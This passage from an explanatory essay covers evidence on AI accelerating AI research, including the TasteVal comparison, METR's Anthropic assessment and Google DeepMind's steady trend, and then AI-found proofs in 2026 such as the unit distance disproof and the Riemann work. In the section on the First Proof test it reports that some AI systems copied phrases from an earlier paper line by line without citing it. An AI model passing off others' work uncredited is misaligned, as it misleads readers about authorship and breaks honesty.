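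The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. But the models' final performance relative to the experts, measured by the quality of the result after the full 40 hours, has doubled steadily every 14.6 months.

Both trends can be right because progress usually slows towards the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours gaining the final 5% of the score. A slightly better model might reach the same score at hour 20 and would count as twice as efficient. The three-month figure therefore measures savings in chip time, not a doubling in the quality of research.

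### What the fixed coding agent does to the comparison

People and models all use the same coding agent, so a model can't win by programming better than a person. The test compares how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. The coding agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model, although a Claude model may still follow another Claude model's descriptions more easily.

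The experts therefore had an AI programmer but were not allowed to use AI to plan or interpret experiments, which a researcher at a laboratory can do. The 2.3 figure compares a model's judgement with unaided human judgement, and a person working with Opus 5.5 might do better than either.

The division of roles does not seem to have reduced the models' performance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs by itself, and its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the usual arrangement. When working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often.

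In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

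TasteVal gives researchers a quick and reliable score, which is rare in real research. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks. The experts also did not try this version, so their results might have fallen too.

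None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the more successful ones combined published methods, as models tend to do when they propose research ideas. The experts did not invent anything either; 72% of their submissions combined existing methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on one chip may favour combining methods that already work.

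In TasteVal, the researcher is also given a problem, so the test can't show whether people or models are better at choosing one. Two other tests suggest that people still are. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, in which models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

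### Faster progress at Anthropic, steady progress at Google DeepMind

Running time and test scores don't show whether a laboratory's models are improving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff reviewed internal data on test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

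METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

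METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Other causes are possible, and METR thinks they probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

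Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the policy's threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

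Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

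| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | OpenAI | METR, using internal data | Google DeepMind |
| Use of AI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 8 times as much code merged per day as in 2021–2024 | AI writes most production code; people steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes |
| Pace of model improvement | No figure given | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Steady |
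| View of AI's effect | Research is meaningfully faster | About 80% of the acceleration is due to AI | No significant speed-up as of October |

### Why the findings may differ

Kavukcuoglu's remark could be consistent with the October report, because improvements may become harder to find as models get better. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI's help doubled it, the index would rise as steadily as before even though half of the gain depended on AI. The remark also concerned a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. An executive's comment in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

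Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used different indexes, which may contain different tests. METR's own estimate for Anthropic varies considerably with the method, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

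The companies may also differ in how much work their agents do without help. By the formula above, agents ten times as fast as people would double the overall pace if they took over about 56% of the work. If they took over only 20%, the pace would rise by a factor of 1.2, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend after only a few new models. At Google DeepMind, 88% of code changes still involve people, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic has published no directly comparable figure.

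I think a real speed-up at Anthropic is more likely than not, since nearly all of METR's estimates suggest one and the company's computing power doesn't explain it. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and Google DeepMind's result is a good reason not to assume that it is the same at every laboratory.

It is also unclear whether the speed-up will continue to grow. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that extrapolating a compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an economic model of AI research. In that model, if AI ran the whole laboratory, its improvements could sustain further improvements without more chips under most of the assumptions they tried. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers,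 this happened only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

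## The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether a system with repetitive habits can still outperform a diverse group of people. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on its style, and many people have usually already tried the famous problems. In 2026, AI systems solved many of those problems, and by autumn they were producing proofs faster than people could read them.

### The unit distance problem

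In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if you place n points on a plane. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance that occurs in many directions in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15², so a grid point has 24 neighbours at distance √325 but only 4 at distance 1.

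In larger grids, some distances occur in even more directions, and the number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness, and most experts agreed. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

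The model's proof generalises the grid. Mathematicians can treat grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to find distances with many directions. The model instead used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, called algebraic number fields, where each prime splits into more and more factors.

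Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof. If f measures the size of the number system, their arrangement has at most a^f points and at least b^f/2 pairs at distance 1, where a and b are constants and b is larger than a. It follows that

pairs ≥ ½ · points^(log b / log a)

and this exponent stays above 1 however many points there are. In their example it is only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, but that is enough to refute the conjecture. One of the nine mathematicians, Will Sawin, later raised it to 1.014.

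The model produced the proof in one attempt. OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it specifically for mathematics. People chose the problem, then checked and simplified the proof. Mathematicians had also spent several decades developing the theory that shows the necessary number fields exist. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that four mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

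### Breadth in one model

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős problems, argues that a person could have found the counterexample only by spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, thinking it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number fields, and knowing enough of the relevant theory to finish. If one mathematician in ten met each of these conditions independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

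Human variety was therefore less useful here than you would expect from the number of mathematicians. Geometers knew the problem and number theorists knew the tools, but few people knew both. Most of those who tried the problem also believed the conjecture was true. Their errors were highly correlated, in the sense used earlier for panels of judges.

Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and came close to the right idea. He had thought of using larger and larger fields, but they are hard to reason about and often lead nowhere. Sawin points out that the natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other fixed number field. Every such field gives essentially the same number of pairs as Erdős's grid, so this step gives no sign that changing the field will help.

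The model got past these obstacles in a single session. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, read its written reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples. It went quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the important one. Covering the same range would take several human specialists, and somebody would have to bring them together. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks such a group would have found the counterexample if it had looked for one, but she sees no reason why anyone would have assembled the group.

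Models tend to repeat themselves when they propose research ideas, but this does little harm in a search for a proof, where one good idea is enough. Their default habits can still hinder the search. Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, and more if they implied that the problem was easier than it was.

Breadth also has a limit, which Tim Gowers describes in terms of hints. If an expert could reconstruct a proof from k yes-or-no hints, a blind search without them would have to try up to 2^k combinations, or about a thousand for ten hints and a billion for thirty. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed only a few hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction". A broad search alone would not find a proof that depends on many surprising steps.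 Gowers nevertheless expected AI to soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### The August view and the autumn's proofs

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI had not yet reached that point. They divided AI's results into two kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and known techniques applied where experts had not thought to use them. They called both "relatively low-hanging fruit" and said no AI had built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

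The description fitted the evidence at the time. Its main example of a counterexample is to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a system of polynomials passes a certain test, another system of polynomials can always undo it. Anthropic's Claude found a system that passes the test but that no other system of polynomials can undo. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

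The autumn results were much harder to describe as low-hanging fruit. In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The problem was one of seven that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000 (Willison, 2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that it can be extremely hard to satisfy many constraints at once, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own partial result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

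Proofs in this field often use a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a test can catch errors by reading it in only a few places. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told Aaronson that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Experts would have expected one of two other codes. People had supplied the conjecture and a great deal of earlier theory, but the AI's construction does more than apply a known technique to a new problem.

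The same release contained a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, where the real part is 1/2. If so, prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. This result looks more like recombination, since *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

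Anthropic had published an unsuccessful attempt on the full Riemann hypothesis by August. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the company, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the release consisted of a four-page note and computer code rather than an ordinary paper.

Counterexamples featured heavily in the August essay, but Leech and colleagues count them as only 21% of the October results. The Unique Games proof is the best evidence that AI can also invent the objects a proof needs. It is harder to judge whether AI has built a new theory, because a theory's value becomes clear when people understand it and use it on other problems, and few people have understood these proofs yet. The essay's weaker claim, that AI had not built deep and sustained theory, may still be true, though the essay predicted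 that even this would change, probably "sooner rather than later".

### How alike AI proofs are

Nobody seems to have measured how similar AI proofs are to one another, so the evidence on variety is indirect. The October results covered a wide range of subjects. One selection, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics, and 26 in other areas such as logic and quantum computing. All came from the same unreleased model. No single mathematician works on so many subjects at this level, though the profession as a whole does.

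One of Roman Sauer's favourite tricks is to replace a geometric shape with a related object from another branch of mathematics, and he had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding the trick in the AI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Using one method twice is a kind of repetition, but mathematicians also reuse their best tricks. The model differs in that it could draw on everybody's tricks, including Sauer's.

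The written proofs share some faults. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. Yet Henry Wilton, who glanced at many of the papers, thought the quality of the writing varied wildly. These are a few readers' first impressions of the presentation, not the ideas.

A test in June gives some evidence on whether different AI systems find different solutions. The First Proof project gave four systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six problems and that all four systems failed on the same three. Together the systems therefore solved seven, only one more than the best system alone. At least three of the four used ChatGPT, which probably explains some of the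 overlap.

Several systems also solved one of the problems the same way, by adapting a human solution from an earlier paper. Some copied phrases from that paper line by line without citing it. The unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. These findings fit the idea that models share blind spots because they learned from the same texts, but the test used public models from the spring, and the October results came from a much stronger model. The comparison also favored humans, since each problem came from a researcher who had already solved it.

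Some of the variety in AI's results comes from the people who posed the problems. Developers mostly took problems from lists that others had compiled, such as Bloom's website, which in August held 565 solved and 652 open problems. Such lists make a model's output more varied, as different personas did for product ideas, because each problem pushes the model in a different direction. A model choosing its own 4,000 problems might pick much more similar ones, but nobody has published a test of this.

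| Date (2026) | Developer | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4, plus 9 found in old papers | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 6% |

The lists differ in difficulty, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. The October figure would be 9% if it included partial solutions. In all three cases, the model failed on more than 90% of the problems, which a company can obscure by publishing only the successes. Wilton complains that OpenAI did not explain how it selected the problems.

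Failures matter less when attempts are cheap. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,700 to $17,000 per problem it solved in full, which is less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

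### More proofs than people can read

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 papers. If an expert needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take 60 years of work. Hundreds of experts could share the job, but each paper needs a specialist in its subject, and those specialists have other work. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

A computer can do much of the checking if someone translates the proof into a formal language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into steps simple enough to verify automatically. About 42% of the problems in the release came with a complete Lean proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. For most of the October results, nobody had done this when Leech and colleagues wrote about them.

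The Riemann proof was easier to certify because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. The proof was 17 million lines long. Dozens of people ran the code, two programs confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct the day after its release.

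Understanding the proof will take longer. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to get through the original code. A shortened version with 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and would take less than three days at the same speed, though nobody could follow a proof that fast. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved statements for its central inequality. These gaps are only in the explanation, since the Lean code proves the result.

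Computers are rapidly removing the older bottleneck of checking proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Human proofs also benefit, such as the one Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally checked until November 2026.

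A proof's length partly determines how quickly people can use it. The nine mathematicians reduced the unit distance proof to a few pages, and new results followed within days. One of them, Victor Wang, thinks people might have been less willing to check a longer argument. Bloom now sees many AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no person has read or will read. People can still do useful work by shortening such proofs. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős problems outside work, says that current models are clearly better at mathematics but that van Doorn's own final proofs are simpler and more general.

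Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. But AI can build on the results before people understand them. OpenAI's model used two new results from the same release to solve another famous problem, proving that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Four other papers in the release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The slow pace of human reading therefore limits what people learn from the proofs more than it limits how many new proofs AI can find.

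People also need long training before they can read such proofs. Henry Bradford, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts after the October release, worries that bright young people may no longer have enough incentive to go through that training.
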